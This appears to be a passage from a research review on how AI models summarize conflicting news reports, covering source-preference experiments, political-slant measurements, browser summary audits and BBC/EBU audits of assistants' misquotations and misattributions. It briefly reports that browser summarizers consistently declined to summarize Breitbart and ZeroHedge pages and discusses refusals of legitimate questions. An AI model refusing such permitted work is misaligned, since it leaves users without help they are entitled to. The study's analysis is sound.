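In one answer, the model merged two pages that gave conflicting premiere dates for the television season. It wrote that the season premiered on 4 April 2017 and that it "was released" on 30 May, with a citation for each date. Each statement matches its source, but together they describe a premiere followed by a separate release, which never happened and which neither page reported.

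Gemini 2.5 Flash also did the scoring, and it agreed with human judgments on 89 of 100 examples, which is accurate enough to trust a gap as large as the one between 36% and 83%. The model's score more than doubled when the prompt named the type of conflict, so it was able to describe a dispute but did so less often by default. A product's hidden instructions could change that default.

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) checks each claim against every document and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. This gives a finer measure than standard faithfulness checks, which pass a claim if any one document supports it. *ConflictScore* counts a claim as conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. In the march example, "marchers threw bottles first" is conflicted because the police report supports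 it and the organizers' report contradicts it.

In one test, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B were given passages on 100 contentious topics and asked to write a three-paragraph report on each. Between 51% and 54% of the claims in these reports were conflicted. Instructions to acknowledge disagreement changed that share by at most two percentage points.

The study shows that reports on contentious topics are full of disputed claims, but not how many of them the models presented as settled, so it doesn't follow that the models hid a dispute in half of what they wrote. Suppose a report reads, "Police say marchers threw bottles first. Organizers say police charged first." If the scoring program drops the speakers when it extracts the claims, it counts two conflicted claims and gives the report the worst possible score. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues suspect that this is why their most detailed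 instructions, which asked for attribution, did not reliably help.

### Which source prevails

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) studied which features of a text lead a model to side with it. The researchers collected web pages that gave opposite answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", and recorded which paragraph its answer matched. They paired each paragraph with at least five opposing ones, in both orders. A paragraph's win rate was the share of these trials in which the model's answer agreed with it.

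The researchers then edited the paragraphs and measured the win rates again. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had little effect on the win rate or lowered it. Adding an opening line to say the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, although the line contained no evidence.

For news, this suggests that a model could favor one article over a better-sourced one just because its wording is closer to the reader's question. Search systems also select passages this way, so a page written to match popular questions could be more likely both to be retrieved and to be favored by the model.

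The models in this experiment are old. GPT-4, the strongest, was the only one whose choices did not track how similar a paragraph was to the question, so newer models may rely less on that similarity. Wan and colleagues also acknowledge that having to answer yes or no from two paragraphs is simpler than real use, where a model can describe both sides. A preference that decides a forced choice might affect only the order or emphasis of a longer summary.

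Their paragraphs came without web addresses or dates, so a model had little information about the sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied the effect of the source directly. They gave 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) pairs of tables about invented people, places and organizations. The tables in each pair differed in one fact, such as a date of birth. They first asked which value was right without naming a source, and then credited each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user.

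The tests measured a model's preference for a source by the change in probability. For example, if a model gave a date a 50% chance without sources, and a 65% chance when that date was attributed to a government agency and a conflicting date to a social media user, its preference for the agency was 15 percentage points. Because the sources were fictional, the models could not rely on what they had learned about real outlets. Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private people and social media users last. They also favoured newspapers with higher circulation.

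If models applied this ranking to the march, they would favor the police over the organizers, treating a party to the dispute as a neutral record-keeper. The experiment did not test this. Its invented agencies were bodies such as a civil registry, which is the best authority on a date of birth.

Schuster and colleagues also let the models choose "Can't be answered", which was the reasonable response to two equally plausible tables. Most models still chose one table's answer most of the time. When no source was named, the three OLMo models gave "Can't be answered" an average probability of 1% or less, while Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59%. In the march example, this option corresponds to the hospital's statement that it could not say how the violence began. A model that avoids such answers might leave that statement out, although a written summary allows it more freedom than a multiple-choice test.

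### Order, repetition and minority views

The order of the articles should not affect what a summarizer reports. Huang and colleagues tested this by measuring how much each summary drew on each of the ten articles. The more faithful models relied mainly on the first and last articles and neglected those in the middle. Padmakumar and colleagues found that the pattern depended on the model. GPT-4o covered the early articles best and Llama 3.1 the late ones, while GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet slightly neglected the middle ones.

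Such a model could leave out the organizers' account of the march merely because their report was fifth in a list of ten. In a product, the search ranking may set that order, and it would then affect both which articles the model receives and how much of each one the summary includes. It is less clear whether current models still neglect the middle. The 2026 models that Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues tested followed the order of their source material more closely than human writers did, but that finding concerns how the models arranged the content, not what they left out.

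Models were also more likely to include an answer when more of the ten articles gave it, which Huang and colleagues could count because they had grouped matching answers. This is often sensible, because a detail that nine outlets report is usually more important than one that appears once. It is not sensible if all nine copied the detail from the same police statement.

To examine each article more closely, Padmakumar and colleagues added 100 machine-written questions per story, ten from each article. A question could be included even if only one outlet answered it. Coverage fell for all four models, from 55% to 48% for GPT-4o and from 48% to 42% for Claude 3 Sonnet. This fits the idea that models lose information found in few articles, although some of the new questions may have asked about trivial details.

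Neither result proves that repetition is the cause, because widely reported answers may also be more important or easier to express. Schuster and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of repetition. They found that repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse a model's preference for a more credible source. This is an error, since the repetition added no evidence. It also suggests that someone could manipulate summaries by publishing the same claim on many pages.

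The *ConflictScore* results also suggest that disputed claims in the models' reports usually had the support of most documents. The published averages imply that about 30% or fewer of the documents that took a position on such a claim contradicted it. This does not prove that the models followed the majority, because the count includes documents that supported only part of a claim.

These experiments are the closest evidence on how models treat minority views, but they measure how rare an answer is among the articles, not who holds it. A view may be rare because the evidence is against it, because few people hold it, or because reporters did not interview the people who do. Each case calls for different treatment, but a summarizer that weights views by frequency would play down all three in the same way.

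*Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (2023) instead requires summaries of film reviews and medical research to reflect the overall balance of their inputs. If most critics disliked a film, a summary of their reviews should be negative, and if someone removes most of the negative reviews, the summary should become more positive. A summary of medical trials should match their combined evidence about a treatment.

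Critics' reviews can be combined by counting each critic as one vote, and medical researchers have accepted statistical methods for pooling trials. News has no accepted equivalent. Counting articles would give extra weight to claims that outlets copy from each other, and weighing articles by their evidence would require a judgment about who is right. Some disputes also cannot be averaged. A midpoint between "the marchers started it" and "the police started it" would be something like "both sides were to blame", a claim that appears in none of the three reports.

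## Measurements of political slant and tone in AI summaries

Two outlets can agree on every fact about a politician and still differ in how warmly or angrily they write. Two studies from 2026 measured whether AI summaries preserve these differences. Each study produced more than 35,000 summaries, too many for people to score, so both used a model judge, a language model that scores texts in place of human raters.

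### A drift toward the center

Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, had nine models summarize 1,000 news articles. The articles were labeled left, center or right in equal numbers, using a scheme from AllSides, which rates the political leaning of American news. Each model wrote four short summaries of every article, with separate prompts asking for a faithful, a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning version. Gemini 3 Pro then read each summary without the article and labeled it left, center or right.

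A slanted or centrist summary counted as a success if the judge's label matched the leaning in the prompt. A faithful summary counted if the label matched the article's own. These are the success rates for six of the models:

| Model | Faithful | Left | Centrist | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 44.2% | 95.3% | 92.4% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.5% | 64.4% | 95.2% | 52.7% |
| GPT-5 | 43.1% | 88.8% | 93.6% | 60.5% |
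| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.6% | 84.5% | 97.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.9% | 51.9% | 95.2% | 32.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 40.8% | 11.8% | 89.4% | 6.8% |

Every model could produce text that the judge called centrist. When a model failed to write a left- or right-leaning summary, the judge usually labelled the result center, and rarely the opposite side. Kennedy and colleagues call this drift "center-collapse".

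The five commercial models scored between 41% and 44% on faithful summaries, not far above the 33% that random guessing among three equally common labels would get. These scores do not mean that more than half of the summaries changed an article's politics. Kennedy and colleagues explain that ordinary articles have a weaker slant than summaries written to order, so they are harder to label. The judge may also be unreliable at labeling slant. In a separate test on 12,000 full articles, Gemini 3 Pro's labels agreed with the AllSides labels at a kappa of only 0.205. With equal thirds, chance agreement is 1/3, so that kappa corresponds to 1/3 + (2/3 × 0.205), or about 47% of articles. The judge is unlikely to match many more labels when it reads summaries, so summarizing may have lowered the scores by only a few points. However, the two tests used different articles, and the study does not give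 the judge's labels for the 1,000 originals.

The drift is harder to interpret because the judge has the same tendency. All the commercial models, including Gemini, chose "center" too often when they labelled full articles. A center label on a summary could therefore reflect bland writing, the judge's bias toward "center", or both. The differences between models are better evidence, because the same judge scored all of them. It labelled 83% of Grok's right-leaning summaries "right" but only 7% of Qwen's, so it could choose "right", and Qwen's summaries must have been much milder.

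Kennedy and colleagues advise reading their results relative to this one judge, which may have its own biases, and note that three labels cannot capture how an article frames a particular issue. They first offer safety training, which can make models overly careful, as one possible explanation for their results, but later conclude that it strongly shapes political framing. The experiment did not vary safety training, so this conclusion remains a guess.

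A center label also does not prove that a summary is even-handed. In *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral*, Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024) asked several older models for neutral summaries of 20,344 articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. The summaries leaned toward the Democrats, most strongly on guns, and their vocabulary converged strongly. A company that adds the word "neutral" to its hidden instructions may get milder text that still favors one side.

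### How many summaries are free of errors

The browser study by Xia and colleagues was an audit of products as users encounter them. Its articles covered politics between January 2024 and June 2025 and came from 15 American outlets, ranging from MSNBC to Fox News. In February and March 2026, a script opened each article in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet and triggered the browser's own summary function, producing three summaries for each of 13,777 articles. The researchers had also planned to include Breitbart and ZeroHedge, but the results leave out both outlets because the browsers consistently declined to summarize their pages.

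The articles supported 82.8% of the summaries' sentences on average, with Edge doing best and Chrome worst. Support hardly varied with the outlet's politics.

Readers see whole summaries, though, and a summary has several chances to go wrong. In the sample that the researchers read closely, 90 summaries contained 880 sentences, or about ten each. If each sentence had an 82.8% chance of support, independently of the others, the chance that all ten had support would be 0.828 multiplied by itself ten times, which is about 15%. The study also counted how many summaries had full support, so this estimate can be compared with the real figure:

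| Browser | Sentences with support | Estimate for ten sentences | Summaries with full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 88.3% | 29% | 25.3% |
| Comet | 83.4% | 16% | 42.1% |
| Chrome | 76.6% | 7% | 12.1% |
| Average | 82.8% | 15% | 26.5% |

The real average is well above the estimate, which suggests that errors cluster in certain summaries. Some articles are harder to condense than others. If half of all summaries had 95% support and the other half 70.6%, the average would still be 82.8%, but about 31% of ten-sentence summaries would have no errors, nearly all of them from the better half. The scoring method may add to the clustering. Before checking a summary, GPT-5.5 rewrote each bullet point as a full sentence that included any context from the heading above it, so one mistake in a heading could introduce an error into every point below it.

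Shorter summaries have fewer chances to contain an unsupported sentence. Edge did slightly worse than its estimate, possibly because its summaries were longer than ten sentences. Even so, about three in four summaries contained at least one sentence that the article did not fully support. This helps explain why a broadcasters' audit of assistants could find significant problems in 45% of answers despite a sentence score of 83% here, although those assistants also had to find their own sources.

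How much the errors matter depends on their kind. A human annotator found 163 sentences in the sample that lacked full support, 19 of which contradicted the article. Adding the two groups together gives this breakdown:

| What was wrong | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Claim or action credited to the wrong person | 51 |
| Implication overstated | 37 |
| Imprecise wording | 27 |
| Accurate background added | 19 |
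| Material from elsewhere on the web page | 19 |
| Invention | 9 |
| Correction of the article's own mistake | 1 |

Xia and colleagues conclude that most errors were minor, and many clearly were. One summary described two stock indexes as Indian, which is true but was not in the article. Another took the name of a city from the title of a video on the page. Outright inventions made up only about 1% of all sentences, but they were spread over nine summaries, or one in ten.

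The most common error is more harmful when sources disagree. According to the researchers, it often arises when a summarizer combines statements, so that "A said X" and "B said Y" become "A and B said X and Y". In one article, a single rights advocate predicted that about 200 immigration agents would start sweeps in Chicago before dawn, while local officials had said only that they expected raids in several cities. The summary attributed the details to both advocates and officials. In the march example, the same error would produce "Police and the hospital say that marchers threw bottles first", which makes it seem that a neutral witness confirmed one side's claim.

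### Less anger, and somewhat less slant

The researchers then had GPT-5.2 label every article and summary for ideology, for its stance toward each party, and for anger and fear. An older kind of classifier labelled negative tone. On average, 30.8% of the articles with an ideological slant had a less slanted summary, and 94.7% of the neutral ones had a neutral summary. Summaries reduced anger for 56.1% of the angry articles and added it to 2.3% of the others. They reduced fear for 21.2% of the fearful articles and added it to 11.7% of the others.

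So about seven in ten slanted articles kept their slant. These rates also do not show how the whole collection changed, because they have different bases. There were more neutral articles than slanted ones, so even a small share of neutral articles gaining a slant could offset much of the reduction. The study's label counts allow a simpler comparison:

| Share of texts with this label | Articles | Edge | Comet | Chrome |
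|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 21.2% | 15.8% | 19.4% | 16.7% |
| Right-leaning | 18.0% | 9.4% | 17.9% | 15.5% |
| Negative | 49.1% | 35.3% | 38.3% | 35.0% |
| Some anger | 59.5% | 20.2% | 40.6% | 33.3% |
| Some fear | 77.6% | 65.3% | 72.4% | 71.8% |

Comet reduced the slant of 19% of right-leaning articles, yet the share of right-leaning texts barely changed, because almost as many summaries gained a right-leaning label as lost one. Some of these label changes may be errors by the judge. If it wrongly calls a neutral article right-leaning and then labels the summary correctly, slant appears to fall even though the summarizer didn't change it. Such errors should mostly cancel out in the totals, so they are a more reliable measure. By that measure, anger fell sharply in all three browsers, while slant fell sharply only in Edge and barely changed in Comet.

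Summaries sometimes made the news more alarming. The researchers read 70 articles that expressed no fear but for which all three browsers had produced a more fearful summary. Most often, the summaries had turned a long, hedged discussion into a few blunt claims. Summaries of nuanced articles about a contested primary election, for instance, might use words such as "flashpoint" or "conflict". In one case, the summaries kept the same facts but changed their order. The article began by saying that a fire was under control, whereas the summaries began with the fire breaking out.

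For stories on immigration, the Middle East and crime, summaries added fear to calm articles at a slightly higher rate than they reduced it in fearful ones, though the differences were not statistically significant. They are still a reason not to assume that summaries always calm readers, particularly on subjects where an article's hedges may keep readers from overestimating a threat.

### Why praise for Republicans faded most

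The browsers neutralized 41.2% of the articles that favored Republicans, compared with 22.6% of those hostile to Republicans. For Democrats, the figures were almost equal, at 34.9% and 33.3%. The Republican gap appeared in every browser and was widest in Edge (53% versus 24%).

To find out why, Xia and colleagues read 20 of the articles along with their 60 summaries. They noticed that praise often depends on upbeat wording, selective emphasis or one-sided quotation, all of which a summary can easily tone down. Hostile articles more often consist of specific criticism, which a summary has to keep to convey what the article was about. If this were the whole explanation, a similar gap should have appeared for Democrats, but it did not. The researchers add that criticism of Democrats was often a side theme in articles praising Republicans, and side themes are easy to drop. Among the anti-Democratic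 articles, 27% also favored Republicans, while 14% of the anti-Republican articles also favored Democrats.

The explanation is plausible, but it rests on five articles of each kind. It also cannot account for the differences between browsers, because all three summarized the same articles. Edge neutralized 53% of the pro-Republican ones and Comet 31%, so something in Edge's model or instructions must have contributed. Xia and colleagues found that Edge usually introduced its output as a "clear, concise summary", but wrote "neutral" instead of "concise" for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones. This wording is too rare to produce the whole gap, but it suggests that Edge responded differently to the two kinds of article. The researchers accept that Edge may be biased.

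The label counts also show whether the gap changed the overall balance of what readers would see. Dividing the number of hostile texts by the number of favorable ones gives these ratios:

| Hostile texts per favorable text | Articles | Edge | Comet | Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward Republicans | 5.0 | 7.2 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Toward Democrats | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Comet and Chrome hardly changed the balance of tone toward Republicans, because they also softened many hostile articles and gave some neutral ones a favorable summary. Edge clearly worsened it. All three browsers made the balance toward Democrats less hostile. The net effect on this set of articles therefore favored Democrats, slightly in Chrome and Comet and more strongly in Edge.

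A different design could separate the summarizer's bias from differences between the articles. In *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, Zhou and Tan (2023) swapped the names of Donald Trump and Joe Biden in the same news articles and compared the summaries. Because only the name changed, any consistent difference must come from the summarizer's response to it. Zhou and Tan found such differences, including less emphasis on Trump. The summarizers they tested are several generations old, but the same test on Edge would show whether its summaries weaken praise for a Republican more than identical praise for a Democrat.

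### How far to trust a model judge

Xia and colleagues compared the model's labels with a human coder's on 25 articles and 75 summaries of those articles. The model and the coder agreed on 80% of the texts for ideology, 92% for stance toward Democrats, 82% for stance toward Republicans, 80% for anger and 74% for fear. Two human coders agreed on ideology for 79% of the texts, about the same rate as the model and the coder.

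Most of the disagreements about ideology were by one point on a five-point scale. "Left" is also one point from "center", and hardly any of the articles had a more extreme label than that. Nearly every reduction in slant is therefore a one-point move, the same size as the judge's typical error.

Another problem is that the judge was instructed to ignore views that an author merely quotes, paraphrases or describes. Suppose a columnist writes, "The president has betrayed these workers," and a summary reads, "The column argues that the president has betrayed these workers." The judge should mark the column as slanted, but if it follows its instructions, it may mark the summary as neutral because the summary only describes the argument. The reader gets the same argument from both. Some of the measured reduction in slant could therefore be attribution, which a good summary should add.

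Length could have a similar effect, because a short text gives the judge fewer signs of slant. Neither Kennedy and colleagues nor Xia and colleagues scored summaries by human writers for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the toning down comes from AI and how much would happen whenever anyone shortens an article.

Research on other texts suggests that model judges do well when a category is clear and worse when it requires interpretation. Kunjar and colleagues found that models reached kappas of up to 0.63 when identifying news frames, while the same models reached 0.80 or more when judging whether an article was mainly about mpox. People also struggle with vague categories. In *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained*, a 2026 analysis of news about a measles outbreak in Bangladesh, two coders reached a kappa of only 0.37 when they sorted items into positive, neutral and negative, but 0.78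 when they used two categories. A third analyst then settled disputes about each item's stance by applying written rules, and a model matched the resulting labels at 0.89. This suggests that clear rules help models as well as people.

Agreement scores fall considerably on hard cases. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), which compared pairs of texts about international conflicts, Claude's agreement with human annotators was 0.69 on randomly chosen pairs, close to the 0.81 between the humans. Across the full sample, half of which the researchers had picked for maximal disagreement, its agreement was about 0.50. The choice of test items can also make models look better than they are. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) reports 97% to 99% agreement for the best low-cost models, but its benchmark contains only items on which three leading models had already agreed, which leaves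 out the ambiguous cases that occur in news articles.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three models judged whether political answers were for, against or neutral on an issue, and each pair of models agreed on between 61% and 72% of the answers. The judges in *PoliticsBench* (2026) agreed much more closely, but they shared a bias. They gave a balanced text +15 on a scale where a clearly left-leaning text averaged +50 and a clearly right-leaning one −62. A panel with a shared bias like this would keep making the same error. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise found that majority votes add little when judges' errors depend on each other. Dependent errors are also why multiplying the sentence scores gave the wrong share of error-free summaries.

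Such errors can change a study's conclusions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the labels. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. For tasks involving ideology or frames, the rate exceeded 65% with some models and prompts. Wrong conclusions were most common when a result was close to the threshold of statistical significance, and less common when effects were larger. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so GPT-5.2 may do better.

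By that standard, the fall in anger is the most secure of the browser findings, since it is large and appears in every browser. The gap between 41.2% and 22.6% is also too wide to dismiss as random error, although part of it could still have arisen if the judge misclassified praise for Republicans in long articles or short summaries. Small differences between topics deserve much less confidence, as would results from the same method in other languages until someone checks it there. For Albanian news, *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (Hoxha and Qirici, 2026) found that two automatic systems agreed on whether an article was positive, neutral or negative in only 59% to 62% of cases.

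### Relief from partisanship, or a loss of meaning

Researchers disagree about whether it is good for summaries to tone down their sources. Xia and colleagues count a shift toward neutral as desirable when they report their results. In an earlier study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) treat every change in sentiment, including this one, as an error because they think a summary should be no more positive or negative than its source. They had four older models summarize 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN. Between 22% and 26% of the summaries had a different sentiment from the interview. Negative interviews became neutral slightly more often than neutral ones became negative.

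There are good reasons to welcome the change. Xia and colleagues cite evidence that highly partisan news makes people more hostile to the other party, and that negative news lowers well-being and drives some people away from politics altogether. Someone who gives up on the news because of its angry tone might still read a calm summary. Readers who mainly want to know what happened also lose little when a summary leaves out an insult or a sarcastic aside.

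But anger can be part of an article's meaning. The researchers acknowledge that readers learn from tone and emphasis how urgent or important a journalist thinks an event is, and that open partisanship at least lets them see where an outlet stands. An investigation into deaths in custody may be angry because its reporters believe that officials could have prevented them. A summary that lists the deaths in an even tone is faithful sentence by sentence, but it omits the moral judgment, one of the four functions of a frame. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) addresses this loss with a method for preserving an article's moral framing in its summary.

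A summary can avoid much of this loss by reporting the outlet's judgment without endorsing it. "The newspaper calls the deaths a scandal and blames the minister" is calm and still tells the reader what the newspaper thinks. "The newspaper discusses the deaths and the minister's role" is equally calm but omits the accusation. A judge could label both sentences neutral, so the published figures cannot show how often toning down the language helped the reader and how often it concealed the outlet's view.

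Edge's wording can weaken the accusation without removing it. A Comet summary stated that an article "argues that blaming Trump" for a problem is misleading. Edge's summary stated that the article discusses whether Trump is responsible and that the criticism oversimplifies key facts, which makes the argument look like one point in a balanced discussion. Calmer wording can also make any remaining slant harder to notice, because it removes lexical bias but leaves any informational bias in place. A judge that sees only the summary cannot identify which facts the summarizer left out.

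If AI summaries of Fox News and MSNBC articles both move toward the center, readers who compare the outlets should see less difference between the summaries than between the articles. The browser study makes this probable, at least for anger, but does not measure it directly, because the researchers compared each summary with its own article and not with a rival outlet's summary of the same event. Neither study shows whether the summaries would make readers less partisan, because neither had people read them and report what they believed.

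Neither study tested how AI systems merge articles, since each summary drew on only one. The browser summaries misattributed statements by combining speakers within a single article, which suggests a greater risk for an assistant that answers from ten articles and has many more speakers to confuse. The assistant must also choose whose tone to adopt, and an even tone could make a disputed claim sound settled.

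## Journalists' audits of assistants' answers about the news

Public broadcasters have run the largest tests of how well assistants find and summarize news reports. They asked publicly available assistants questions about the news, and their journalists rated the answers. These audits include the search engines and hidden instructions that the controlled tests left out. But the broadcasters could not control which articles an assistant received, so when an answer omits one side of a dispute, the assistant may have dropped that side or never found it.

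### The BBC's first test

In December 2024, the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news and told them to use BBC News sources where possible. It normally blocks the assistants from its websites but lifted the block for the test. According to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*, 45 BBC journalists rated the answers on seven criteria, including accuracy and source attribution. They found significant issues in 51% of the answers and at least minor ones in about nine out of ten, according to Tobitt's *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* (2025). The share of answers with significant issues ranged from just over 40% for Perplexity to over 60% for Gemini. Peter Archer, who leads the BBC's work on generative AI, told Borchardt (2025) that the BBC had expected some inaccuracy, but perhaps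 not that much.

Some answers reversed the facts. Gemini wrote that the NHS, Britain's health service, advises smokers to quit by methods other than vaping, but the NHS recommends vaping to smokers who want to quit. Others were out of date. Copilot relied on a single BBC live page from 2022 for the latest on Scottish independence. ChatGPT and Perplexity both described rises in the energy price cap as UK-wide, although the BBC articles they cited said the rises did not apply to Northern Ireland. In the 62 answers that quoted BBC articles, the journalists found eight quotations that differed from the cited page or did not appear on it.

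The study also found a case of false balance. In an answer about Lucy Letby, a British nurse convicted of murdering babies, Gemini wrote that it was "up to each individual to decide" whether she was guilty, which treats a court's verdict as a matter of opinion. The answer could have reported the conviction and attributed any doubts about it to the people who hold them. Copilot made a different mistake, editorialization, which means adding a judgment that the cited source does not contain. It concluded that Prime Minister Keir Starmer had offered "a comprehensive plan". Three of the four cited sources were BBC articles, so a reader could have taken the praise for the BBC's own view.

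### Twenty-two broadcasters and 30 questions

The BBC then led a larger audit with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters. The EBU published the results in October 2025 as *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. They shared a core set of 30 questions based on what their audiences had searched for, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" and "Who is the Pope?"

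Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster asked the free versions of the same four assistants the 30 questions, starting a new chat each time and keeping the default settings. The Finnish broadcaster Yle did so in both Finnish and Swedish, so there were 23 sets of answers and 2,760 possible answers in total (23 × 30 × 4). The audit excluded refusals and failed attempts, and journalists could not get to a few other answers, which left 2,709 rated answers. Some broadcasters also asked about local stories. The percentages exclude those answers, but some of the examples come from them.

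The 271 journalists rated each answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on each of five criteria. Accuracy meant that the facts were right on the day of the answer and that direct quotations matched their source. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. Sourcing meant that the cited pages supported the claims, which is close to faithfulness, but an answer with no direct links also counted as a significant failure. The other criteria were whether the answer separated opinion from fact, whether it editorialized in the broadcaster's name, and whether it gave a non-expert enough context.

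Overall, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had at least a minor one. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. Six percent presented opinion as fact, and 6% of the answers that used the broadcaster's content editorialized. These figures add up to more than 45% because many answers failed on several criteria.

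The EBU also published the raw counts, which give these rates for each assistant:

| Answers with a significant issue | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On any criterion | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| Accuracy of facts | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Accuracy of quotations (if any) | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% |
| Context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% |
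| Opinion given as fact | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Editorialization | 4% | 3% | 11% | 7% |

Gemini had by far the highest overall rate of problems, mostly because of sourcing, but the lowest rate of significant factual errors. It gave no direct links in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it credited a claim to a broadcaster ("sources such as RTBF say") but linked to another outlet or gave no link, which no other assistant did in more than 4% of its answers. Without Gemini, the overall rate across assistants falls from 45% to about 34%.

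The 45% figure combines two different faults, missing links and getting the news wrong. Missing links are still a serious fault when reports disagree, because the reader can't find out who made which claim.

Copilot, by contrast, had some of the best sourcing and made the fewest errors in quotations, but it left out context more often than the other three assistants. Journalists at the Swedish broadcaster SVT attributed the omissions to its answers being the shortest.

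The EBU also compared how often answers to each of the 30 questions had significant issues, excluding sourcing. The rate was highest for "Is Trump starting a trade war?", at 48%. It was 47% for a question about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, 46% for one about the reasons for the US bombing of Yemen, and 40% for "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", about Hungary's then prime minister. The lowest rate, 9%, was for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Each question received up to 92 answers, so a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

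Reports thus differed on most of the hardest questions, because the facts were changing or the answer depended on a judgment. Models also did much worse on disputed questions in the tests by Cattan and colleagues. But the audit can't show that disagreement itself made the questions harder, since many of the hard questions also required more detail than the easy ones.

### How the answers failed

Many of the errors the journalists described match the three failures in the march example. The audit did not count answers by those categories, so the cases below show that each failure occurs in real products, but not how often.

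Assistants mostly merged reports from different dates. Journalists at Yle noticed that assistants often combined such reports into a single misleading story. When the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked who the pope was, Copilot wrote that "the current pope is Francis" and, in the same answer, that he had died on 21 April 2025. The first statement had been true until that day, but an up-to-date report would not include both.

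Other merged answers read more smoothly and were harder to catch. When Germany's ZDF asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Copilot implied that the controversy had led to his later resignation as an adviser to President Trump. The ZDF page it cited was a photo gallery that did not address the question. The BBC received an answer from ChatGPT about Peter Sullivan, who spent more than 38 years in prison before a court quashed his murder conviction. ChatGPT wrote that the police had reopened the investigation after he was cleared, but according to the cited article, they had begun while his appeal was still under way. The BBC's journalist considered the error unfair to the police, and rightly, because it makes them look slower than they were.

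Flattening took several forms. The clearest case came from Czech Radio, which asked what China exports. Copilot cited an article based on a radio debate between two opposing views but gave only one of them. Even if every sentence in the answer matched the article, a reader would not have known that there had been a debate.

In another answer, an assistant gave one side of a dispute without attributing it. Radio-Canada, Canada's French-language public broadcaster, asked how Trump had calculated his tariffs. Copilot replied that the United States was imposing tariffs equivalent to those of its trading partners, taking into account subsidies, taxes and regulations. That was the White House's explanation, and several economists had refuted it. Adding "according to the White House" would have made the sentence faithful, but the answer would still have lacked the economists' side. Copilot also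 took a Czech politician's praise of NATO from an interview and stated as fact that membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history".

Assistants also understated uncertainty. Soon after the earthquake in Myanmar, a US Geological Survey forecasting model estimated a 35% probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. Several assistants repeated the range without the probability. In an answer to Italy's Rai, Perplexity wrote that the figures "have not been officially confirmed", which makes a forecast sound like an unconfirmed death count. A BBC journalist complained that Gemini's answer, like all the others, failed to simply say "we don't know".

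The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 core and local questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in the BBC's first test. Refusing is a poor substitute for reporting uncertainty, because readers can learn a lot from an answer that explains what nobody yet knows about a disputed event. The BBC/EBU toolkit published with the audit lists an over-confident tone and refusing legitimate questions as separate faults.

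Altered quotations were among the clearest distortions. Of the 1,053 answers that quoted someone directly, 12% had significant errors in the quotations. When the BBC asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity quoted Sharon Graham, the leader of the workers' union, as saying "drastic pay reductions", when she had said "savage pay cuts". The same answer contained two other quotations that the BBC could not find anywhere. In an answer for ZDF, Perplexity changed a quotation's meaning as well as its tone. The European Parliament had said that the criteria for EU membership "are not up for negotiation", but Perplexity quoted it as saying that Turkey's criteria "remain unmet".

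One misquotation probably came from combining reports. ChatGPT wrote that Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, had called the US tariffs a "stupid trade war". He had said "It's a very stupid thing to do", which several outlets paraphrased by reporting that he denounced a "stupid" trade war. Radio-Canada's journalist suspected that ChatGPT had put the paraphrase in quotation marks.

Other answers attributed opinions to the outlet that had reported them. Gemini, in an answer about Orbán, referred to "critics, including SVT and other news sources", although SVT had only reported what his critics said. Gemini also credited the Belgian broadcaster VRT with a financial economist's remark about the chipmaker Nvidia, and Copilot credited ZDF with a climate researcher's finding. For a reader trying to understand a dispute, this is worse than a wrong number, because it makes a news organization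 look like a party to it and hides the person whose expertise or interests the reader might want to weigh.

A ChatGPT answer for the Swiss broadcaster SRF was accurate but unfaithful to its source. It said that the European Union had repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary, but the SRF article it cited for the claim said that the EU was reluctant to criticize Hungary.

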